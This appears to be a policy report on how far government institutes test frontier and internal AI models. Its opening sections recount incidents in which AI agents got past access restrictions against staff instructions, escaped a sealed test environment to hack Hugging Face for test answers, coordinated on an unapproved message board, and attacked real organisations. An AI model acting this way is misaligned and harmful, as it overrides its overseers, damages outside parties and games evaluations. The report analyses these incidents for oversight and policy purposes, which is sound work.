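On 20 July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not revealed.

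In one case, staff told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The task's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point.

OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen it. The task was a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the next six record-setting entries cited the model's method. One of Anthropic's models also found the post during a test that an outside company was running, and built on it. The harm was slight, but an unreleased model had changed what people and other AI systems did outside OpenAI.

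OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It added a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When it then replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. By 20 July the model had been back in limited use for several weeks, and OpenAI had observed no serious failures in that time.

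In its account, OpenAI does not mention any test by a government institute or say that it told officials before publishing. A short government test might well have missed the problem, since the company's own evaluations did. The case therefore supports the argument for careful internal use, but also shows that this approach depends heavily on the developer noticing a failure and choosing to act on it.

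### The attack on Hugging Face

The following day, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability in an environment meant to be sealed. The models got out and searched Hugging Face's systems for the answers to the test.

About 700 agents, each a copy of a model working on its own, directly attacked Hugging Face over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved, according to METR's findings reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

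#### Had a government tested the models?

UK AISI had tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the best-known model involved in the attack, and OpenAI cited the institute's results in its disclosure. But Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an unreleased model carried out most of the attack. OpenAI called it a research prototype that "was never intended for public release", and no government test of it is publicly known.

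A third, unreleased model may also have taken part, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. The person said OpenAI had not trained this model with some of its usual techniques. Whether the government tested it is also unknown.

UK AISI's work on GPT-5.6 Sol had shown that models could sustain long, complicated cyberattacks, so the institute had given a general warning. But it could not have told OpenAI how the prototype would behave without seeing the prototype. Even testing it might not have prevented the attack, which also depended on weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment and on how many agents worked together.

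The monitoring that OpenAI had described the day before, which covers everyday internal use, was not running. The company had deliberately left it off during the hacking test so that it could measure the models' full abilities.

#### When did officials know?

Officials seem to have learned of the attack before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. According to Reuters, OpenAI detected the activity only after defenders had contained it and the FBI knew about it. OpenAI first said only that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Both accounts can be true if the team discovered the activity late.

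According to Business Standard, a person familiar with the matter said OpenAI had been in contact with the US government since learning of the breach, and a spokesperson confirmed contact with law enforcement and other authorities but gave no dates. A White House official said Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. None of these accounts mentions CAISI.

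By 26 May, about six weeks before the main events in July, one OpenAI team had noticed that models under test had reached the open internet. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as Metz and Stone reported. It is not publicly known whether the company told any official in May.

Members of Congress knew no more about the attack than the public did. In a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), the chairman and the senior Democrat on the cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing on 31 July. They based their description of the attack on the company's posts and press reports. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, noted that policymakers' knowledge depended on voluntary disclosure and urged Congress to ask what rules OpenAI had for telling the government.

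### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected, each by a different model.

The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unnamed internal research model. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside testing company, Irregular, had left the connection open because of a misunderstanding with Anthropic. Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. Mythos 5 reasoned that it was still in a simulation and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The internal model compromised one company's application, then concluded that the target was real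 and stopped.

Anthropic suggested that newer models might respond better to such a discovery, but acknowledged that three uncontrolled cases are weak evidence for a trend. The internal model had also attacked a real company before it stopped.

UK AISI examined Mythos 5 before its June release, but no government test of Anthropic's internal model is known. That model was already working in a private contractor's test environment. A company can therefore put an unreleased model through outside testing without involving a government institute.

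The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic did not start its review until 23 July. By its own account, published on 30 July, it identified all three incidents the day after the review began and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The account gives no date for telling a government. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time it published had not noticed the break-ins, so officials could hardly have learned of them from the victims.

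These cases suggest that internal use can be hard to contain. Employees can watch a handful of sessions closely, but Anthropic had to search more than 140,000 records to find six bad ones, and it searched only because a competitor had reported a problem.

Moving the work to a government institute would not remove this risk. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), UK AISI reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. An institute that accepts more unreleased models, often with reduced safeguards, has to contain them as carefully as their developers do.

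### How much work happens inside

About 30,000 agents run at a time on Anthropic's most-used research platform. That figure does not show how many use unreleased models, and some may do simple jobs. But even if each agent took only one significant action an hour, staff would have 720,000 actions a day to review, so they have to rely on automated monitoring for most of them.

Anthropic wrote in August that its use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional ways of controlling access and monitoring activity. In the spring it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It monitored its internal coding agents, but for most evaluations it only ran automated reviews of a sample of records afterwards. The July incidents happened during evaluations that were covered only by these later reviews. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal uses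 of agents.

Developers sometimes release work produced by a model that they keep internal. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Mathematicians could check the results, but they could not use the model or find out what else it could do. Mathematical papers are fairly harmless, but software written by an internal model could spread a flaw to customers, and testing the public model would not necessarily reveal that flaw.

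Kwon and Casper argue that the public should care about internal models even if every released model is safe. A developer's choices about which models to use in research, and how closely to watch them, affect how fast the next public models arrive and what they are like. Testers who wait until release examine a model that a less visible one has already helped to make.

#### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

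The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' account of the story, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

The decision protected customers, but a developer that shelves a release still has the weights. It can use the model to write code, produce training data or test other models, and it can keep training the model under another name. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI went further by deactivating and encrypting the research prototype and cutting off researchers' access. OpenAI is not publicly known to have done the same with GPT-6.1 Astra.

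GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Its name suggests that it built on work from 6.1, but OpenAI could have started again from an earlier checkpoint. Either way, UK AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra came too late to show what 6.1 had done inside the company.

A model that takes unauthorized actions may also be more dangerous inside the company than outside it. Customers use the model with filters and limited permissions, while an internal copy may have access to the developer's code and computing power. A fault that makes a model unfit to sell can therefore matter more if staff keep using it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

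### Government tests of unreleased models

The 40-odd evaluations by CAISI, the government's testing centre, included models that NIST described in May as still unreleased. Staff from across government can take part in the evaluations, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies, regularly gives feedback. A finding about an internal model could therefore reach people well beyond CAISI.

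This is direct evidence that a model does not have to be released to be tested. But developers may have already planned to release some or all of these unnamed models. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5 five weeks after NIST's statement. The statement does not show whether CAISI had ever tested a model that its developer never planned to release.

Executive Order 14409 also lets a developer ask about a model still under development, which could include an internal system. But the request would have to come from the developer, which has little reason to make one if it isn't planning a launch. The most likely reason would be to get the government's help protecting the model from theft.

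### Other ways to learn about internal models

People outside the company can get some information about internal models through state laws, federal guidance or outside evaluators. The developer prepares most of this information, and none of these routes gives a government institute an automatic right to run its own tests.

| Route | Who receives information | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
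| California's SB 53 | State emergency officials | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports | Quarterly; within 15 days for incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | State officials | Similar summaries and incident reports | Quarterly; within 72 hours for incidents |
| October 2026 practices | CAISSI and the NSA | Details of incidents and near misses | After the event, if the company agrees |
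| Embedded evaluators | Outside specialists | Depends on the access the company gives | During development |

#### State laws

The two state laws in the table explicitly cover internal use. Kwon and Casper compared them as they stood in January 2026 and found that both required summaries of risk but not the underlying test results. Neither law provided for an independent check of the summaries. Both left important terms undefined, such as how much use counts as "extensive". New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 is a third state law with reporting duties for frontier developers.

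California protects certain employees who report dangers, while the New York law that Kwon and Casper examined did not. This protection matters for internal models because an employee may be the only person able to tell officials that a summary has left something out. New York instead requires developers to register, so officials know which companies should be reporting but not which models those companies have.

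If the signals OpenAI noticed by 26 May had counted as a reportable incident, California's 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen on 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 29 May, had its law been in force. A report under either law could have led an official to ask whether OpenAI had closed the hole.

But California's definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack caused neither. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can also count, if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could reasonably have concluded in May that it did not have to file a report. The quarterly summary covers risk more broadly, but one written at the end of June would have reached officials only days before the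 attack and might not have mentioned the incident.

Lawmakers could widen the definition to include any case where a model gets out of its intended environment. The state office handling the reports would then receive more about minor faults, such as a wrongly configured test, and would need staff who could tell which ones mattered. CAISI would be an obvious partner for an office with few AI specialists.

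#### The October practices

The practices that CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October fit the July incidents better. They cover significant actions that nobody instructed and that break an operator's controls or policies, including implicit policies, according to The Vanguard USA.

The Hugging Face attack clearly meets this definition of a reportable incident, which does not require that anyone be hurt. Anthropic's incidents are less clear, because the company told its models to break into a target and set no limits on where they could look. But it plainly intended them to stay inside the simulation, so the incidents probably qualify under the definition's reference to implicit policies.

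The agencies also recommend that a company resume training or testing only if its senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. They want it to preserve the model and its environment for investigators, which could give the government much better evidence than a summary. They also want it to confirm that its monitors and shutdown controls work before restarting any agents. ExecutiveGov reports that the practices draw partly on CAISSI's own experience of testing frontier models securely.

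The agencies remind companies of any legal duty to report cyber incidents to CISA, but sharing details about the model is optional, as are the other practices. A Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. The requirement would cover several leading developers but not a company that avoids military work.

#### Embedded evaluators

In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Of these routes, only this one could put an outsider close to a model while staff are still developing and using it. The auditors promised under the White House Accord would instead check whether a company's controls work as intended.

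Embedded evaluators could see a model change from week to week, notice when staff gave it more access, and learn about models that no one plans to release. Kwon and Casper say regulators cannot find out these things for themselves. But evaluators who spend months inside a company may become reluctant to criticise it, particularly if it pays them or can end the arrangement.

The terms of the outside review of the Hugging Face attack limited what it covered. METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, published a 91-page analysis on 26 August. OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period made sense for studying the attack itself, but it excluded May, when a team had noticed models on the open internet.

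An evaluator already working inside OpenAI might have heard about that discovery the same week. To make use of it, they would have needed permission to investigate a problem they hadn't been assigned and to tell CAISI what they found. Without permission to tell CAISI, they could have pressed OpenAI to act, but the government would still have learned nothing until July.

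## How much frontier capability passes through government testers

Between September 2024 and September 2026, 15 launches set a new capability record. In between 40 and 93 per cent of them, a government institute had access to the model before the public did. The range is wide because of missing documentation. The share would differ if developers, points of capability or everyday use were counted instead of launches. None of these methods can include models that companies keep internal.

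| What one counts | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Developers near the leader that have an American testing agreement | 50% | 100% |
| Record-setting launches that followed a test or early access | 40% | 93% |
| Points that those launches added to the record | 58% | 95% |
| Use of tested models | Unknown | Unknown |

### Developers near the frontier

In September 2026, the ten highest-scoring models in Epoch AI's running list, *Models*, all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. GPT-6 Astra led with an ECI of 166, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had 164. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with each other developer's highest-scoring model as of 1 September.

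| Distance from GPT-6 Astra | Developers added at this distance | Total with an agreement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 points | OpenAI, Anthropic | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Up to 9 | Moonshot AI, Google DeepMind | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Up to 10 | Alibaba, xAI | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Up to 11 | DeepSeek, Meta | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| Up to 15 | Z.ai | 4 of 9 | 44% |
| Up to 20 | Thinking Machines Lab, MiniMax | 4 of 11 | 36% |

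When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's "time horizon", according to Epoch AI. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes in half of its attempts. If that relationship still holds, a model 10 points behind GPT-6 Astra can handle tasks about a quarter as long. Such a model can still be dangerous. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was 9 points behind, took over a simulated company network once in ten attempts.

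The rows for 9 and 10 points deserve little weight. The six developers from Moonshot to Meta all scored between 155.2 and 157.3, and their 90 per cent intervals overlap, so any cutoff that separates them is arbitrary. Another edition of the index scored GPT-6 Astra at 167, which would put DeepSeek and Meta just outside 11 points and raise the share at that distance from 50 to 67 per cent. It is more defensible to exclude all six, which gives two of two developers, or to include all six, which gives four of eight.

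In the larger group, the four developers without an agreement are Meta and three Chinese companies, so four of the five American developers have one. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks. If so, Moonshot and DeepSeek may be further behind than their scores suggest.

Microsoft has an agreement but does not appear in the table. Its highest-scoring model in the data is Phi-4, from December 2024, 35 points behind GPT-6 Astra. The data include no newer Microsoft models, so the company's models may have improved since. But on the available scores, only four of the five American agreements are with companies that build models near the frontier.

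Google has probably moved up since September. Its Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon were the models Anthropic's next releases had to beat, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Three developers would then be at the top, all with testing agreements. An agreement doesn't mean that a model was tested, so the launches themselves need to be checked.

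### Launches that set a record

The table lists every launch that raised the record after Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024. "Yes" means someone has publicly confirmed a government test or early access before release. "Uncoded" marks launches whose system cards still need checking. The steps use unrounded scores where Epoch AI gives them.

| Launch | Record | Step | Confirmed before release? |
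|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview and o1-mini, September 2024 | 136.6 | +6.6 | Yes, for o1-preview (access only) |
| o1, December 2024 | 142.7 | +6.0 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 144.6 | +2.0 | No, only after release |
| o3, April 2025 | 147.1 | +2.4 | Uncoded |
| o3-pro, June 2025 | 147.5 | +0.4 | Uncoded |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | +2.5 | Yes |
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 150.3 | +0.3 | Uncoded |
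| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 153.1 | +2.8 | Yes (access only) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 155.1 | +2.0 | Uncoded |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 156.2 | +1.2 | Uncoded |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 158.6 | +2.3 | Uncoded |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 161.7 | +3.2 | Uncoded |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 162.5 | +0.8 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 164 | +1.5 | Not stated |
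| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 166 | +2.0 | Yes |

The total of 15 record-setting models is lower than an earlier count of 21. It consists of 13 models up to Fable 5, based on the scores of 1 September 2026, plus Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The total rises to 20 if it includes weaker models that beat the old record on the same day as a stronger model, such as GPT-5.5 alongside GPT-5.5 Pro.

Institutes are confirmed to have had early access in six of the 15 launches, so the lower bound is 40 per cent. The upper bound is 14 of 15, or 93 per cent. It assumes early access in every case that is uncoded or not stated, and excludes only Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the older count of 21, the same six confirmed models give a lower bound of 29 per cent, and the upper bound is 95 per cent.

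The true figure is probably in the upper half of the range. All seven uncoded launches were from OpenAI, which had an agreement with the American centre throughout and had confirmed government access to o1-preview, o1 and GPT-5. But five of the seven are Pro versions, which an institute might well have skipped if it had already examined the ordinary version.

A stricter standard that excludes the two launches marked "access only", o1-preview and Gemini 3 Pro, lowers the minimum to four of 15, or 27 per cent.

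### Weighing launches by capability

A launch that barely beats the record counts as much in that calculation as one that raises it by 6 points. To weigh them by capability, one can add up the steps instead. The record rose by 36 points, from 130 to 166, and the confirmed launches contributed:

6.6 + 6.0 + 2.5 + 2.8 + 0.8 + 2.0 = 20.7 points

Government testers tested or had access to the models behind at least 58 per cent of the rise in frontier capability. The upper bound is about 95 per cent, which excludes only Gemini 2.5 Pro's 2 points. Counting only launches with a confirmed test lowers the minimum to 31 per cent.

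The minimum is higher than in the count of launches because of two launches in 2024, o1-preview and o1, which account for 12.7 of the 20.7 confirmed points. From then until September 2026 the record rose by another 23.3 points, of which only 8.0, or 34 per cent, came from launches with a confirmed test or early access. Institutes may have tested most of the rest too, but the public evidence of testing since o1 is much weaker than the overall figure suggests.

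Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so new results can change the scores of older models. In the edition that put GPT-6 Astra at 167, the total rise is 37 points and the minimum is 56 or 59 per cent, depending on whether the extra point goes to Fable 5.1 or to GPT-6 Astra. Older models' scores can change more. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150.0 on 1 September but 152 in a later edition, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 153. The steps of less than a point in the table could therefore disappear or double, though this would not change the total share by much.

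Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* gives the best score on the index by late November as 173 but does not name the model that holds the record. The confirmed share of the 43 points would be 64 per cent if an institute had tested every model behind the 7-point rise since GPT-6 Astra, and 48 per cent if it had tested none of them.

There is good reason to expect something nearer the higher figure. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic says UK AISI tested Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before their November release. This is the first clear public sign that the company has resumed sharing new models with the institute after withholding Mythos 5.1. OpenAI has also confirmed a British test of GPT-6.2 Astra, which IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates to 17 November. No pre-release test of Gemini 4 Carbon is publicly known.

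#### How long the leader was a tested model

Adding up each tested model's gains over earlier models can undervalue a test. When UK AISI examined GPT-6 Astra, it could measure all of the model's abilities, including those that earlier, untested models already had. Another approach is to count the days on which the strongest released model was one that an institute had received before launch.

From the launch of o1-preview on 12 September 2024 to that of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 there were 721 days. Models with confirmed early access held the record on 362 of them:

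| Record-holder | Days |
|---|---|
| o1-preview and o1-mini, then o1 | 194 |
| GPT-5 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 84 |

That is 50 per cent, or 48 per cent without the 18 days when Fable 5 was off the market. Uncoded models led for 335 days, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 22, and Fable 5.1 for the remaining two.

The longest stretch without a confirmed leader lasted 180 days, from GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to Fable 5 in June 2026. By the end, GPT-5.5 Pro was 8.6 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, the last confirmed record-holder. UK AISI knew more than that gap suggests, because it had tested Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic never released that model to the public, so it is not among the record-setters.

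According to Epoch AI, a new model took the lead about every seven weeks on average, and o1's lead of a little over three months was the longest since GPT-4's. If a government used its full 30 days to review each record-setting model, the review would take up more than half the average time between records.

### What people actually run

Government testing can cover almost all record-setting models but a much smaller share of the models people use. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been about 8 points behind the best closed ones since January 2026. A count of record-setting models therefore leaves out Chinese and open-weight models, however many people use them.

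Epoch AI's September data include 58 models released between January and mid-August 2026. Four of them set records, and all four came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so developers with agreements made every record-setter. Across the full 58 the picture is different:

| Developers | Models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 |
| Anthropic | 7 |
| Google DeepMind | 7 |
| xAI | 4 |
| Chinese developers | 22 |
| Other developers without an agreement | 7 |

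Companies that now have an agreement released 29 of the 58 models, or half. Google and xAI released five of those before they announced agreements in May, so only 24 models, or 41 per cent, came from a developer that had announced an agreement by the day of release. The share that an institute tested must be lower unless the institutes examined every minor version.

Ideally one would weight each model by its share of use:

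coverage by use = sum of (share of use × 1 if tested, or 0 if not)

No public count for 2026 appears to measure users or tokens from all the main developers on the same basis. Companies choose which user totals to publish, and nobody can observe how much people use downloaded weights on their own machines. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reported in July that American companies were increasingly moving to cheaper Chinese models, but gave no figures.

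An invented example shows how far apart the two kinds of coverage could be. Suppose that institutes test every record-setting model and that people divide their use like this:

| Type of model | Share of use | Tested before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Record-setting flagships | 20% | Yes |
| Cheaper models from the same companies | 45% | No |
| Closed models from other companies | 10% | No |
| Open-weight models | 25% | No |

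Government testing then covers 100 per cent of record-setting models but only 20 per cent of model use. The share of use covered rises to 65 per cent if a test of the flagship also counts for cheaper models in the same family.

Counting the relatives of tested models is more reasonable for capability than for safeguards. Cheap models also catch up with older flagships quickly. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Sol, its model for everyday work, scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost. It also claims that Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on a coding benchmark at about a fifth of the cost. OpenAI ran or reported these comparisons itself. If they are right, an institute that tested GPT-6 Astra in September already knew roughly how well a cheap model would handle such work by November, but not whether that model could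 withstand a jailbreak.

The more important measure depends on the danger. Someone who wants to hack a bank will look for the strongest model they can get, so coverage of leading models matters most for that threat. A common fault, such as a tendency to obey instructions hidden in emails, does more damage in a widely used model than in a stronger one that few people can afford, so coverage of widely used models matters more for such faults.

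### Why 40 evaluations do not mean 40 tested releases

CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations, which NIST published on 5 May 2026, is not enough to work out what share of released models CAISI tested. Between August 2024, when they signed their agreements, and 4 May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released 40 models that Epoch AI has scored. Dividing the evaluations by the releases would suggest that CAISI had tested 100 per cent of these models, even if it had missed some.

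The match is a coincidence, because the total includes tests done both before and after release. By then, CAISI had published findings on five Chinese models that were already public. NIST also refers to "models that remain unreleased", so at least two more of the evaluations were of unreleased models.

The number of evaluations may exceed the number of models tested, because a tester may examine an early checkpoint of a model, then a later one, and then attack the final safeguards. NIST has not explained whether it counts that as one evaluation or three.

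For a rough idea of the effect, suppose that the total was exactly 40 and that each Chinese or unreleased model took one evaluation. That leaves 33 for other models. If all 33 went to OpenAI and Anthropic, the answer depends on two further assumptions:

| Assumption | Models tested before release | Share of 40 releases |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluation per model, all before release | 33 | 83% |
| Two evaluations per model, all before release | About 16 | About 41% |
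| Two evaluations per model, half the models after release | About 8 | About 21% |

NIST has published nothing that rules out any of these. The share could be even lower if CAISI counted the American models it tested only for comparison with Chinese ones. If it had already begun testing Google's or xAI's models, those would also have to be subtracted from the 33. A list of models with the dates CAISI received them would settle the question, even without test results.

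### The American centre's silence

Such a list became less likely in June 2026. White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments and to remove its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The article carried a Wall Street Journal report that relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

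The same people said CAISI kept evaluating models internally, so the number of confirmed American tests could fall after June even if CAISI tested more models. Comparing the public record before and after that month would mostly measure the change in publication policy. UK AISI's findings on Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra became public, while any American findings on them stayed largely hidden.

The motive for the halt is disputed. Some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and saw the halt as a way for Cairncross and his allies to gain more influence over testing. Security officials may also have had good reasons to keep findings about hacking confidential, but that would not explain withholding the names of the models tested. OpenAI sided with CAISI and called for it to have more resources and responsibilities.

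The halt was not complete at first. Assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both came out in July. Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models, though nobody has said so publicly. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The centre was still not publishing on 8 November, according to an Associated Press report by Garance Burke, carried by ABC News.

#### Three directors in about a year

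Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted four days as director in April 2026. Straight Arrow News reported that the administration forced him out over his ties to the company. The Wall Street Journal reported only that some officials believed the administration's feud with Anthropic was behind his departure.

Chris Fall took over, then resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting director, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. He was still doing both jobs in November. An acting head can keep tests running but may find it harder to negotiate with companies or resist White House pressure.

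#### Money and staff

The Associated Press calls the American centre "tiny" but doesn't give its headcount. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and a budget about eight times the American centre's $10 million a year.

Epoch AI's list grew at a rate of about 87 models a year in the first eight months of 2026. If each body spent its entire budget on testing all of them, the American centre would have about $115,000 per model and UK AISI about $920,000. Developers released record-setting models at a rate of only about nine a year, so the American centre would have roughly $1.1 million for each of those. It could afford to test every record-setting model on that budget, but not every model that people use.

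#### The missing denominator

Officials have not disclosed which models qualify as covered frontier models, so even a full list of tests would not show what share of them the government had tested. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for records about the voluntary framework under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

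The counts also give every confirmed test equal weight. Sayash Kapoor, who researches AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act in the real world (November report, carried at greater length in Argentina's La Nación). A tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake along the way. The public record rarely includes enough detail to tell such a test from a thorough one.
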